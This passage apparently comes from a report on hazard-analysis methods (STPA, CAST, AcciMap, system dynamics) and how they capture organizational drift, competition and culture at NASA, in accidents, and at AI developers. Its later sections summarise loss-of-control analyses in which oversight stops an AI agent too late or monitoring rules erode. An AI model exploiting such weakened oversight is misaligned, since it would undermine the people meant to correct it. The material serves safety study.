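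| Growth of each cut (r) | Weeks left after 6 releases | Weeks left after 12 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 6.1 | 0 |

After six releases, testing time differs by less than a week across the three cases. After twelve, the company has four weeks of testing, two weeks or none, depending on r. The race model covers only one race, so it cannot show pressure build up from one release to the next.

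An incident starts a balancing loop. The company is alarmed and restores the ten weeks, but memories fade and the cuts resume. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) reports a similar cycle in a small model of the shuttle programme, built after the Columbia accident. Risk crept up undetected as safety budgets shrank and staff grew complacent. The paper concludes that an organization should examine its safety carefully when it seems most successful.

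### The analysis of NASA's Independent Technical Authority

NASA introduced the Independent Technical Authority after the Columbia accident to improve decisions about safety. Its senior engineers, called technical warrant holders, had a separate budget and separate managers to protect them from schedule and cost pressure. NASA asked Leveson's group at MIT to help find a way to tell whether the authority was succeeding.

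The first half of the analysis resembled an ordinary STPA. The researchers defined the hazard as poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. They wrote safety requirements, drew the control structure and traced each requirement to the people responsible for it, which revealed some omissions and overlaps. They then looked for four kinds of risk: the authority might approve an unsafe decision, block a safe one, take too long, or decide well without affecting how NASA built and flew its spacecraft. They identified 250 risks.

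For the second half, they built a system dynamics model from nine smaller models, which covered risk, the authority itself, the launch rate, the ageing of the shuttles, the resources for safety, the skills of the safety staff, the quality of their work, learning from incidents, and managers' perception of the programme's success. Schedule pressure, budget pressure and the fear of reporting problems were all variables in the model. An ordinary control structure has no standard place for them, but in this model each had a value that could rise and fall and affect the others.

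Dulac and colleagues ran the simulation 200 times, randomly varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than 75 percent of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time but slowly weakened, because people came to regard safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere.

In the remaining runs, the authority gained influence quickly and then collapsed. It was short of some combination of resources, staff and support, and past a certain point its decline became self-reinforcing. Incidents multiplied, and the overworked safety staff issued more and more waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. After accidents, NASA put more resources into safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to make much difference.

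The 75 percent depends on the range of assumptions the researchers chose, so it is not the probability that the real authority would succeed. Each run also covered 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, which is far longer than the shuttle flew. The exact numbers matter less for the finding that a safety body can either sustain itself or collapse, and that late funding may not rescue it.

In the simulation, the accumulation of waivers, which people often treat as a sign of danger, became significant only once risk was already rising rapidly. The number of problems under investigation gave earlier warning. As it grew, investigators first worked faster, then cut corners, and finally could not keep up. Another promising early sign was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees quickly notice which jobs carry prestige.

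About three quarters of the 250 risks corresponded to variables in the model, and the researchers could rank these by how strongly they responded to changes in its assumptions. The researchers reported as a weakness that the warrant holders relied on "trusted agents", engineers who also worked on the projects and so faced the pressure that the warrant holders were supposed to escape. An analyst could probably have found this from the control structure alone, by asking who else the agents worked for.

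### Where the numbers came from

A simulation needs an equation for every link, including the effect of schedule pressure on how carefully people work. It also needs a number for the level of risk that managers perceive, which nobody can measure directly.

The researchers based the NASA models on Leveson's long association with the agency, interviews with current and former employees, accident reports, books and press articles, and NASA's plan for the new authority. They tested each of the nine smaller models separately before joining them. In one test, they removed the outside pressures and checked that the model behaved sensibly. For example, the resources for safety should stay constant without schedule or budget pressure. Such tests catch mistakes in the equations, but they can show only that the model behaves as its builders expect.

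Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, present the group's later model of NASA's programme to develop new spacecraft. The group interviewed 44 employees, who helped to develop and validate the model. In the model, enforcing the schedule very aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2 percent but greatly reduced safety. Delays lead to pressure, which makes people work harder for a while, but then they become exhausted and make mistakes, and correcting these uses up the time they had saved. Giving safety a higher priority reduced costs, because good early safety work meant less rework.

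This result supports Leveson's view that safety pays in the long run, but it isn't independent evidence, because the researchers built the link between safety work and rework into the model. The result depends on how strong they assumed that link to be. Employees can confirm that exhausted engineers make mistakes, but they probably can't say whether a given amount of pressure raises the error rate by 10 or 30 percent.

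In 2005, Dulac and colleagues acknowledged that such models took much effort and expertise to build, and that the proposed warning signs still needed testing on the real system. For an organization without a research group's help, the models' most reliable output may be the diagram of loops, which people can draw and argue about without numbers.

Nobody appears to have published a system dynamics model of an AI developer. The work closest in subject, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), is qualitative. It argues that four mechanisms from past disasters already operate at AI developers: production pressure, false assurance from earlier success, organizational structures that keep information from decision-makers, and weakening independent oversight. It says that each generation of models released without a catastrophe makes it harder to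 argue for stricter standards. It therefore recommends treating earlier releases as precedent rather than proof, and demanding new safety evidence for each more capable model.

Their historical cases are the Challenger accident, Three Mile Island and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They chose these because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. For AI developers, they rely on evidence such as the public departures of safety researchers. Comparing evaluation times across successive releases would be a more direct test. A developer could easily do this from its own records, but it would also have to show that any reduction wasn't simply due to faster tests.

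AI developers could also drift in a way that the shuttle models did not include. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how staff come to rely more and more on AI models for safety-relevant work, such as code for safety evaluations, where the scoring thresholds become looser. As people understand less of what the AI is doing, their control weakens even if the AI has no harmful aims. An evaluation could then still get its full ten weeks but become less effective.

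### Patterns that recur

*A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, offers some of the benefits of system dynamics without a full simulation. Marais traced the apparent conflict between performance and safety to their different time horizons. A company measures performance every quarter, but learns about safety indirectly and over many years. At the example company, the benefit of saving half a week appears at the next launch, while the harm may not appear until ten launches later. A committee that looked at all thirteen releases together would see less of a conflict, since the company could lose more time to one serious incident than all the cuts had saved.

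Marais also collected archetypes, patterns of feedback loops that recur in accidents across industries. They include complacency, safety programmes that disappoint, and safety fixes with unintended effects. Others are specific to NASA, such as the harm done by short-term cost savings and by treating the shuttle as an operational vehicle. An analyst can compare an organization with these patterns before modelling it from scratch.

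One archetype, in which safety practices stagnate while technology advances, applies especially well to AI. Suppose the example company never cuts its ten weeks, but its models learn to work for days without supervision. The old tests were designed for models that answer questions, and they may miss what a new model can do in a long task. The company would then have moved closer to the boundary without changing its evaluations, and an analyst who looks only for relaxed safeguards would not notice.

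### Leading indicators

The *Handbook*'s leading indicators, which warn that a safety assumption no longer holds, take much less work than a simulation. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) takes the assumptions from the hazard analysis, which makes the indicators specific to one organization. Collecting more data is no substitute for these indicators. The shuttle programme was gathering 600 metrics a month just before the Columbia accident, and none helped reveal the programme's drift.

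Leveson adapted the idea from a planning method that the RAND Corporation had developed for the US Army. Besides the indicators themselves, it has several parts:

- Shaping actions help to keep an assumption true. The example company could make its deployment software refuse any model that the evaluation team has not signed off.
- Hedging actions prepare for the assumption to fail. The company could practise withdrawing a model within an hour.
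- Signposts are expected changes that trigger a review. Before it trains a model that can work for days without supervision, the company could reconsider whether ten weeks of its existing tests are enough.
- Assumption checking means asking regularly whether the assumptions still hold, which can catch changes that nobody expected.

To choose what to monitor, the analyst asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely this is. That avoids the hardest problem of the simulations, because nobody has to put a number on pressure. Two indicators for the example company might be these:

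| Assumption | Indicator | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Every evaluation gets ten weeks | Weeks of testing completed before approval, compared with the original ten | Below nine weeks, the committee cannot approve release until the board agrees in writing |
| Evaluators have time to explain every odd result | Number of unexplained results per evaluator at the time of approval | Above two, the committee postpones approval and the company assigns more staff |

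The nine-week limit would trigger a response at the fourth release, when testing takes eight and a half weeks. That is nine releases before testing falls to four weeks. A rule that allowed each evaluation to be up to a week shorter than the last would never trigger a response. Testing time therefore has to be compared with the original ten weeks, which is also a simple way to make Rasmussen's boundary visible.

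Unexplained results may accumulate before anyone changes the schedule, much as investigations did in the NASA model. But the count of unexplained results includes only those that people report, so it will fall if evaluators keep their doubts in their own notes. The company should therefore look into a sudden drop as well as a rise.

An indicator is useless if nobody acts on it. Two years before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, an audit found that many of the safety devices were inoperable or inadequate, but the company did not make sure they were fixed. Leveson therefore wants a response to each indicator planned in advance, partly because people tend to explain away warnings that conflict with their other goals. The example company's board could also drift, by agreeing to half a week less each time the committee asks. This would be harder if each request listed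 every exception the board had already granted.

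## Whether analysts using these methods find organizational causes

An analyst can set up a warning sign for shrinking evaluations only after realizing that something could shrink them. STPA lets analysts consider funding, rewards, rivals and culture but mostly doesn't require it, so whether they find such causes depends largely on what they do in practice. Researchers have tested this by applying several methods to the same accident, by measuring how far different analysts agree, and by checking predicted risks against a reference list or a later incident. Most of the tests are of CAST, which analysts use after an accident, so they give only indirect evidence of what an STPA analyst would find beforehand.

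### AcciMap

In these tests, researchers most often compare CAST with AcciMap, which Rasmussen introduced in the same 1997 paper as his model of drift. An analyst using AcciMap puts decisions, actions and conditions in boxes on six levels. Government policy and budgets are at the top, followed by regulators, company management, operational management, the people and physical processes directly involved, then the equipment and surroundings. An arrow joins two boxes wherever one contributed to the other.

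These arrows represent influence, whether or not one party has authority over the other. Suppose the example company releases its model in week six, and a novice uses it to break into a hospital's network. An analyst drawing an AcciMap could write "rival announces a March launch" in one box and "committee approves release in week six" in another, then connect them. The analyst would not have to decide whether the announcement was a control action or whether the rival had any goal in making it.

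This makes indirect influences easy to record, but AcciMap does not require the analyst to look for them either. It has no built-in list of causes, so the contents of the boxes depend on the analyst's judgment. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) adds that AcciMap highlights decisions rather than the factors that influenced them. An arrow from the rival's announcement also doesn't show what anyone at the company should have done differently. A CAST analyst has to name the constraint that somebody failed to enforce, which at least gives a starting point for a remedy.

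### A gorge walk and a derailment

*Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) compared AcciMap, STAMP and HFACS, a checklist of human errors and the conditions behind them. A different analyst applied each method to an accident in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge, where six students and their teacher drowned during a guided walk. The results differed significantly, and Salmon and his co-authors recommended AcciMap with an added list of typical failures for the activity being analyzed. However, some of the differences may have come from the analysts rather than the methods.

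*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) examines a train derailment that killed one passenger near Grayrigg, in north-west England, in February 2007. The train ran over a set of points (movable rails that direct trains from one track to another) whose connecting bars had failed one after another. Five days earlier, a local manager had volunteered to combine a routine inspection with one of his own, but had then forgotten to check the points.

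Waterson drew an AcciMap. Underwood did a CAST analysis and another based on a model that Australia's transport investigators use. All three analyses relied on the official investigation report. The two researchers then reviewed each other's work and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

The analyses found causes beyond the forgotten inspection. The AcciMap linked the shortage of time for inspections to local policies on when staff could go onto the track. The chart based on the Australian model also included staffing demands, longer working hours and underreporting of faults. It had no entry for budget or safety culture, though tight staffing may well have had a financial cause. The case offers little evidence about competition, because Network Rail, which maintained the points, had no rival in running the national tracks.

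Underwood and Waterson left the government level of the AcciMap empty because the official report contained nothing to put there. An analyst would record decisions about public funding at this level. The CAST analysis had a similar gap, because the researchers could not tell whether Network Rail's extensive reorganization since 2002 had gradually made an accident more likely.

CAST gave a clearer account of the system's structure and of the feedback that managers lacked, but it took about twice as long as either of the other analyses. Underwood and Waterson also found it hard at times to separate the reason for an unsafe decision from its context. For example, time pressure is the reason if a manager skips an inspection because time is short, but it is context if the manager skips it for another reason while everyone is in a hurry. CAST has headings for both, so an analyst who picks the wrong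 one still records the pressure.

### Eight analyses of the Uber crash

The clearest evidence about competition comes from the Uber crash in Tempe. Stanton and colleagues analysed the crash with eight methods, as part of a project to choose one for investigating road collisions in Britain. A report published by the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, includes the full diagrams. The AcciMap and the STAMP-CAST diagram treat indirect influences very differently.

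| Influence | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Investment opportunities; expected economic growth | Not named |
| Competition | Competition to release the first fully autonomous vehicle | Not named |
| Encouragement without an order | Arizona's governor encourages Uber to test there | Not named |
| Safety culture | Not named | Not named |
| Missing rules | No technical standards for automated vehicles | No standards; no regulations for testing |

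Only one of the two diagrams includes competition, probably because of the categories used in the STAMP-CAST diagram. The same researchers produced both diagrams from the same information, so a lack of evidence cannot explain the difference. Stanton and colleagues sorted the problems at each level into poorly enforced constraints, poorly executed control actions, and inadequate or missing feedback, and competition fits none of these categories. They comment that complex human and organizational factors are harder to place in STAMP, and that it assumes a hierarchy where the real relationships may not be hierarchical.

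However, this was a short version of CAST that left out the heading for context, where competition could have appeared. The example therefore shows that analysts can easily omit competition from a CAST analysis, even when they know about it, but not that CAST has no place to record it.

Including competition also made little difference to the remedies. Stanton and colleagues derived 21 possible recommendations from the AcciMap, such as national testing standards, two people in each test car, and phones locked in the glovebox. None of them mentions competition or investment. One of them, mandatory test permits, might have restrained all the competitors equally, but Stanton and colleagues did not present it as a response to competition.

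Both diagrams omit safety culture because Stanton and colleagues had only a preliminary official report and press coverage to work from. The NTSB had not yet found that Uber's safety culture was inadequate.

Stanton and colleagues rated AcciMap the best of the eight methods overall. They judged that only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered every level from equipment to government. They also scored the methods against seven principles of accident causation taken from Rasmussen, and AcciMap satisfied six. They acknowledge that this is to be expected, because AcciMap is based on Rasmussen's own work. Salmon, one of the three experts who made the ratings, had already recommended a form of AcciMap in 2012. The diagrams are better evidence than the ratings because anyone can check what the diagrams contain.

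### How far analysts agree

If different analysts using the same method list different causes, a cause missing from one analysis may reflect the analyst more than the method. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four published analyses of the 2014 sinking of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry, which killed more than 300 people. Two used AcciMap and two used STAMP.

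The two STAMP studies shared 65 percent of their causes, while the two AcciMap studies shared 38 percent. Studies that used different methods shared as little as 8 percent. In an earlier conference version, Filho and colleagues reported the first two figures as 61 and 31 percent, so the exact percentages probably depend on how researchers decide that two causes are the same. For example, an AcciMap of the example company might list "investor pressure" where a CAST analysis lists "the committee approves release in week six because funding is uncertain". A strict comparison could count these as different causes.

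Even 65 percent is hard to reconcile with some claims made for CAST. Kwon analysed the sinking in a 2016 MIT thesis and concluded that CAST had identified a complete set of systemic causes, much broader than those in two official Korean inquiries. The set may well be broader, but two analyses that list different causes cannot both be complete.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested agreement more formally in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, which covers AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and a newer method called AcciNet. They compared different analysts' work, and the same analyst's work on different occasions. Reliability was weak to moderate for all three methods. Different analysts agreed significantly more when they used STAMP-CAST, but none of the methods made individual analysts significantly more consistent between occasions.

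The structure of STAMP-CAST probably explains why its analysts agree more. Analysts who work through the same control loops tend to record the same kinds of problems, but they may also overlook the same things. If two analysts examine the example company's commands and feedback and neither thinks of the rival, they will agree about competition because both missed it. AcciMap's lower agreement could partly reflect analysts noticing different but real pressures. A reliability score therefore can't show which method is better at finding indirect influences.

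### Missing evidence at Shell Moerdijk

An analyst can also be unable to establish an organizational cause because the accident report gives too little information. In her analysis of the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant, Leveson praises the Dutch Safety Board, which investigated, for going well beyond a list of failures, but she writes that some of the reasons for Shell's inadequate safety management can only be surmised from the Board's report.

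Shell's staff were warming the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene before restarting it. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, the pellets that speed up the plant's normal chemical reaction. Scientists had shown this for the original catalyst, but nobody repeated the tests after its composition changed. The changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions prevented an explosion.

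Leveson wanted to know why the people who analysed the hazards at Moerdijk still held the old belief. Shell might not have recorded the earlier incidents in its safety information system, the designers might never have checked the system, or they might have known about the incidents and thought them irrelevant to their plant. The report also said little about how the design had passed Shell's reviews. Leveson argues that investigators who had treated the accident as a control problem could have asked the people involved why they made these decisions.

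Leveson's method led her to the right questions, but the evidence was not enough to answer them. However, the questions she lists about the catalyst all concern information. She does not ask whether new tests would have cost too much or delayed production, although CAST allows this. The article contains only part of her analysis, so she may have considered this elsewhere. Still, a company can fail to repeat a test because nobody knows it is necessary or because somebody doesn't want to pay for it, and the two problems need different remedies.

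The gaps in these analyses can be sorted by whether the analysts had the missing information.

| Analysis | What it leaves out | Did the analysts have the information? |
|---|---|---|
| Grayrigg, AcciMap | The government's part in the accident | No |
| Grayrigg, CAST | Whether reorganization had increased the risk | No |
| Moerdijk, CAST | Why the automatic controls did not help operators during a restart | No |
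| Uber, both diagrams | Safety culture | Probably not |
| Uber, STAMP-CAST | Competition and investment | Yes, because they put both in the AcciMap |

Only the last omission clearly comes from the method or how the researchers used it. The others would have been hard to avoid with any method, because the analysts could not question the people involved.

An STPA analyst at the example company has no accident report to study, but can ask members of the release committee what would happen to them if they postponed the launch. Missing evidence is therefore a weaker excuse for not finding organizational causes. But because no accident has happened, the analyst lacks an investigator's power to demand documents, and the committee may see no reason to be frank.

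### Tests of prediction

Explaining an accident is easier than predicting one because the analyst already knows which decisions mattered. STPA has to be judged mainly on prediction, and there are far fewer tests of prediction than of explanation.

In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics* (2021), Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested STPA and two other methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and the three methods did not differ significantly. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, the same group tested the validity of three methods for analyzing past accidents (AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet) and called for more research to show that such methods work as expected.

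These tests used signal detection theory, which researchers originally developed to measure how well people distinguish a real signal, such as an aircraft on a radar screen, from noise. In a hazard analysis, each item has four possible results. The analyst can name a risk that is on the reference list (a hit), overlook a listed risk (a miss), name a risk that is not on the list (a false alarm), or leave out an unlisted risk (a correct rejection).

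One way to combine the four counts is a correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

(hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) / √(A × B × C × D)

A is the number of items the analyst named, and B is the number the analyst did not name. C is the number of items on the reference list, and D is the number not on it.

Suppose there are 100 possible risks at the example company, and 40 of them are on the reference list. An analyst also names 40, of which 24 are hits. That leaves 16 misses, 16 false alarms and 44 correct rejections, so the coefficient is

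(24 × 44 − 16 × 16) / √(40 × 60 × 40 × 60) = 800 / 2,400 = 0.33

A coefficient of 0.33 is fairly weak, though the analyst found 24 of the 40 listed risks. If ten of the 40 arise from funding, rivals or culture, the coefficient would be the same whether the analyst found all ten or none, as long as the total number of hits stayed at 24. Researchers therefore can't tell from overall scores whether STPA analysts find organizational causes, and would have to score those causes separately.

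The reference list also limits what a test can show. If an expert compiled the list without thinking of the rival, an analyst who did include it would have that finding counted as a false alarm. This may partly explain why a method that identifies more risks than others does not score better.

### The fertilizer plant

A real incident can replace the expert's list. Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific and useful comparison between STPA and HAZOP, the standard method in the chemical industry. A HAZOP team goes through a plant's design and asks what would happen if some condition deviated from the plan, such as a pipe having no flow.

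The study concerned a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertilizer plant. An experienced team had carried out a HAZOP before the plant opened and recommended 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out, partly because the team had not identified that a valve supplying gas to a seal needed to close when another part of the plant shut down. A separate team then analysed the same system with STPA, using only information from before the plant opened and knowing nothing about the fire. This team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and was less familiar with the plant, but it anticipated the causes of the fire and the necessary corrections.

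The study is good evidence that STPA can find flaws in automation that an expert HAZOP team misses. Its design favours STPA, though, because the comparison centres on an incident that the HAZOP had already failed to predict, so the STPA team could not do worse on that incident. Thomas, who wrote the *Handbook* with Leveson, also co-wrote the study.

The study provides no comparable evidence about organizations. Leveson lists 11 kinds of weakness that the HAZOP did not adequately consider, including missing logic in automated controllers, missing feedback, conflicting commands, unchecked assumptions about operators, and gaps in procedures or training. The list does not include funding, rewards, competition, culture or informal communication. Gaps in procedures or training come closest, but it does not include the causes of those gaps.

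The study could not measure whether either team failed to find organizational causes. The researchers compared the teams' analyses with the corrective actions that followed the fire, and the one corrective action Leveson describes concerns a valve. The STPA team would have received no credit in this comparison for predicting that a tight budget would lead managers to accept an incomplete design.

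Leveson also writes that in published comparisons of the two methods, the HAZOP teams are usually expert, while the STPA teams are often inexperienced and perform the analysis poorly. She adds that many of the comparisons use very simple systems. This is a reasonable objection to studies in which STPA does badly. The fertilizer study avoided the problem of inexperienced analysts by using practitioners with more than a decade of experience in each method.

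The objection is weaker for organizational causes, because an analyst who thinks of investor pressure may be drawing on experience from earlier projects rather than on STPA's four steps. A company that hires a newly trained analyst could then get a much less complete account of its incentives than the method's best results suggest, and might not realize it.

### Combining STAMP with other methods

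Analysts often compensate for a method's gaps by adding a second method. In a 2019 review of 73 accident studies, Hulme and colleagues found that most had used supplementary methods. Stanton and colleagues suggest combining AcciMap with causal loop diagrams or system dynamics to show how an organization drifts. Stringfellow's guidewords similarly supplement STPA with questions about pressure and culture.

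In 2014 Kazaras, Kontogiannis and Kirytopoulos proposed a safety assessment framework that combines STAMP with the Viable System Model. This model, by the British management theorist Stafford Beer, describes five functions that an organization needs to survive in a changing environment. An analyst can check whether somebody performs each one. The table applies the functions to the example company.

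| Function | What it does | At the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Carries out the basic work | Engineers train models; the evaluation team tests them |
| Coordination | Keeps the operating units from disrupting one another | A shared calendar for training, testing and launches |
| Control | Manages the units as a whole, allocates resources and audits the work | The chief executive sets priorities, but nobody audits the evaluations |
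| Intelligence | Watches the outside world and the future | Nobody; news about the rival comes from friends and the press |
| Policy | Sets the organization's identity and balances present needs against future ones | The board sets yearly goals |

The Viable System Model's most useful addition here is its intelligence function, which covers monitoring the outside world. An analyst using the model has to identify who is supposed to monitor rivals and investors, which STPA's four steps do not require. At the example company, the analyst would find that the release committee reacts directly to rumours about a March launch, and that nobody checks them or considers what they mean for the company over several years. The analyst could propose that a named person report on competitors to the board, and that the committee not change a testing schedule in response to a rival until the board has discussed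 it.

This brings competition into the control structure through the company's response, which the company can control, but it does not remove the rival's influence. A well-informed board may decide to hurry for the same reason the committee did, and the race model suggests that accurate knowledge of a rival's progress can make this more likely. The policy function also covers culture only partly. It includes the organization's identity, but an analyst could record the board's official values there and never learn that staff stop raising doubts once the company has announced a date.

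A combined method also takes longer. Underwood and Waterson expected that AcciMap would be about as slow as CAST if it had two more diagrams, one of the people involved and one of how information passed between them. They thought practitioners, who work under commercial and legal pressure to finish quickly, would often choose a faster method over a more thorough one. A hazard analyst at an AI company with a launch date would face the same choice, so the deadline could limit how thoroughly they look for hazards caused by schedule pressure.

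Researchers could test whether Stringfellow's guidewords or the five functions are worth the extra time by giving trained STPA teams the same description of a company and access to its staff. Half of the teams would use only the four basic steps, and the other half would add the guidewords or the functions. The researchers would then separately count the loss scenarios that involve funding, rewards, competition, culture and informal communication. Confidential interviews with people who had recently left the company would be a better source for the reference list used in scoring than another hazard analyst, who might have the same blind spots as the teams. Former staff know what influenced the company's decisions and have less to lose by describing it.

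## What published STPA analyses of AI include and leave out

Researchers have tested STPA and CAST mostly on trains, ferries and industrial plants, but a few analysts have applied STPA to AI. Their work shows what analysts record when the procedure lets them decide how to treat indirect influences. Four of these analyses are detailed enough to compare. There are others, such as Elif Ayvali's 2025 demonstration of STPA in AI development, which Barrett and colleagues cite. The comparison below covers who is at the top of each control structure, and whether funding, competition, culture and informal communication appear as control actions, as causes, or not at all.

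### Three products and the people who make them

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, since revised) applies STPA to three AI systems. The first is a linear regression model being developed in the Netherlands to warn doctors when a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The second, in Canada, uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to choose insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third generates images from text, and some artists use it to storyboard videos. To learn how people develop and use the image software, the researchers held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

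Rismani and colleagues divided each case into three parts, such as data collection, model development and use, and drew a control diagram for each part. In many of the nine diagrams, the controllers are people who build or use the system, such as a data processing team or a hospital database manager. They write that they did not explicitly focus on governance inside or outside the organizations when setting the boundaries of their analysis.

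Deadlines still appear as causes in the scenarios. In one, developers of the image software may lack the time to address safety requirements before a deployment deadline. In another, an analyst responsible for the product's social and ethical risks can't review the training data and write requirements before the launch, which results in a poor safety filter. The researchers connect this second scenario to concerns about a toxic or profit-driven culture in the technology industry.

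This is close to the example company's problem, and ordinary STPA was enough to find it. But the scenario leaves out who chose the launch date and why. The next step would be to add that person to the diagram, with an unsafe control action such as "sets a launch date that leaves no time to review the data".

The sepsis warning shows how an organization can turn advice into control. The warning is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but Rismani and colleagues treat the AI system as a controller if the hospital requires doctors to follow it, even though the software and the message are the same. Senior doctors could probably create much the same effect without a rule by criticizing colleagues who ignored warnings. An analyst who read only the written policy would then draw the warning as feedback and miss that it works as control.

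The researchers also recorded some cooperation that involves no authority, such as doctors working with developers, as inputs and outputs, so the four-way search does not cover it.

### Competition as a cause without a rival on the diagram

Barrett and colleagues chose a narrower system for their prompts about losing control of AI. Their controller is one or more people, such as employees of a company that provides an AI service, and the controlled process contains the AI. They considered the system only while it is operating. They left out management and regulatory layers, except to note that these affect which safety constraints the controller has to work with.

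Some of the causes these analyses identify nevertheless come from the layers they left out. In one scenario, people know they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to. The organization may rely on the system for revenue or competitive advantage, powerful stakeholders may have invested heavily in it, or the decision-makers may have staked their reputations on it. In another, companies or countries relax their safeguards to gain an advantage over those with stronger ones, or possibly because a period without accidents has convinced them that the safeguards were unnecessary.

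These scenarios explain well how competition could affect a safety decision, but the table that practitioners are supposed to use for prompts omits much of the explanation. The table lists the characteristic of AI behind each cause, and the entry closest to competition is "High value of AI creates dependency". A rival is not a characteristic of AI, so an analyst who used only the table would be prompted to consider dependency but not rivals or investors.

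The worked example has the same gap. A fictional intelligence agency uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in chat messages, and human operators oversee it. The example has five types of scenario about the operators. In one, they rely on the agent so much that they don't correct its systematic mistakes. None of the five types involves the agency's budget or pressure from the operators' superiors.

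### A developer's own safeguards

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI developer directly. They used public safety frameworks, risk reports and laws to construct a generic company whose engineers write software with an AI agent. The system is the company, so investors and rivals are outside it.

They used STPA alongside two other methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which is related to STPA, is used to find gaps in a written description of how a system is supposed to work. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst models activities and asks how ordinary variations in them could combine to cause harm, even if nothing fails.

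The three controllers in the STPA control structure are a Safety and Security Oversight function, the software engineers and the AI agent. Oversight is at the top, and the diagram shows nobody who sets its budget, appoints its staff or can overrule it.

Carlucci and colleagues highlight one unsafe control action, in which Oversight stops the agent too late. They illustrate it with two general scenarios, a slow decision procedure and late or missing feedback. An analyst at a company would still have to ask why the procedure was slow. The company might have designed it badly, or managers might hesitate because stopping the agent would delay a product, and these problems need different remedies.

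For STECA, the researchers used a larger model of the same company, with 15 controllers, including an executive-level safety officer but no board, investor or rival. The researchers found four control actions that the public documents describe without naming who performs them, including pausing or restricting the use of a model. The documents do name someone who can authorize temporary use of a model before a full audit. Carlucci and colleagues stress that real companies may have assigned the missing responsibilities without publishing who holds them.

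An analyst studying pressure has to know who would pause a model before asking what that person would lose by doing so. The STECA model also includes employees who report worrying AI behaviour, and it records that the documents specify no channel for telling them what happened next. Leveson gave a lack of such feedback as one reason people stop using reporting systems.

The FRAM analysis includes productivity pressure. Over weeks and months, the company grants more exceptions to its permissions, drops monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keeps the same review requirements while the amount of code grows. Each change is reasonable by itself, but the changes weaken several safeguards at once because they all result from the same pressures, which Carlucci and colleagues identify as productivity, alert fatigue and trust.

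This is a plausible account of drift, but the researchers did not observe it. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, and the researchers had only public descriptions of how work is supposed to happen. The FRAM diagram consists of six activities and does not show the pressures separately. The text describes them as the reason the activities change.

### Capital markets as controllers

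*What Will AI Do to Us?* applies STPA to the whole political economy of advanced AI, by far the widest boundary of these analyses. It is a chapter on a personal website, with no named author or date and no sign of outside review, so it deserves less weight than the research papers. It is still useful for showing how far an analyst can extend the method.

The author lists 14 kinds of controller, 26 control actions, 65 unsafe control actions, nine loss scenarios and 22 remedies. The highest controller is the "global polity", the diffuse source of legitimacy that most of the others depend on. Below it are governments, then capital markets, then the AI developers.

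In one loop, investors fund developers after checking their finances, and developers send back evidence of what their models can do. The developers choose the benchmarks themselves, so investors have trouble testing the claims. If an investor refuses to fund a developer, a competing investor may fund it on easier terms. Investors also press for fast releases to defend market share, and developers amend their safety frameworks between releases to permit the next one. Eventually the public stops trusting the frameworks. The author's remedies include mandatory evaluation by an independent body before deployment, and separating safety decisions from commercial ones inside each developer.

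The part about evidence fits STPA well, since it identifies poor feedback and a way to improve it. The part about pressure is weaker. An investor with reliable test results might fund the most capable developer with more confidence. The author also asserts that funding rounds are quarterly while developers amend their frameworks yearly, and that the funding schedule has more influence, but gives no data. A researcher could test the claim by comparing the dates of funding rounds with the dates and content of changes to published frameworks.

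The author represents competition partly by treating the developers who publish their models for free download as a controller, because free models limit what other companies can charge. This has the same weakness as Spencer's box for the market at Bear Stearns, since nobody decides what the limit should be. A particular developer's decision to publish a model would be easier to analyze.

The other form is rivalry between the United States and China. Each government interprets the other's construction of computing facilities as preparation for hostile use, and its sense of national identity keeps it from considering that the other may be acting defensively. Rivalry here is a false belief in each government's process model, and something like culture prevents the belief from changing. The remedies are unofficial talks between technical experts from both countries, followed by international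 inspections, which could correct a false belief but not change a government's wish to stay ahead.

Because the boundary is wide, AI developers are only one kind of controller among 14, so the model does not separately represent a release committee, its members' bonuses or an evaluator who does not report a doubt.

### The four analyses compared

The table covers what the main text of each work presents.

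| Analysis | Highest controller | Funding | Competition | Culture | Informal communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
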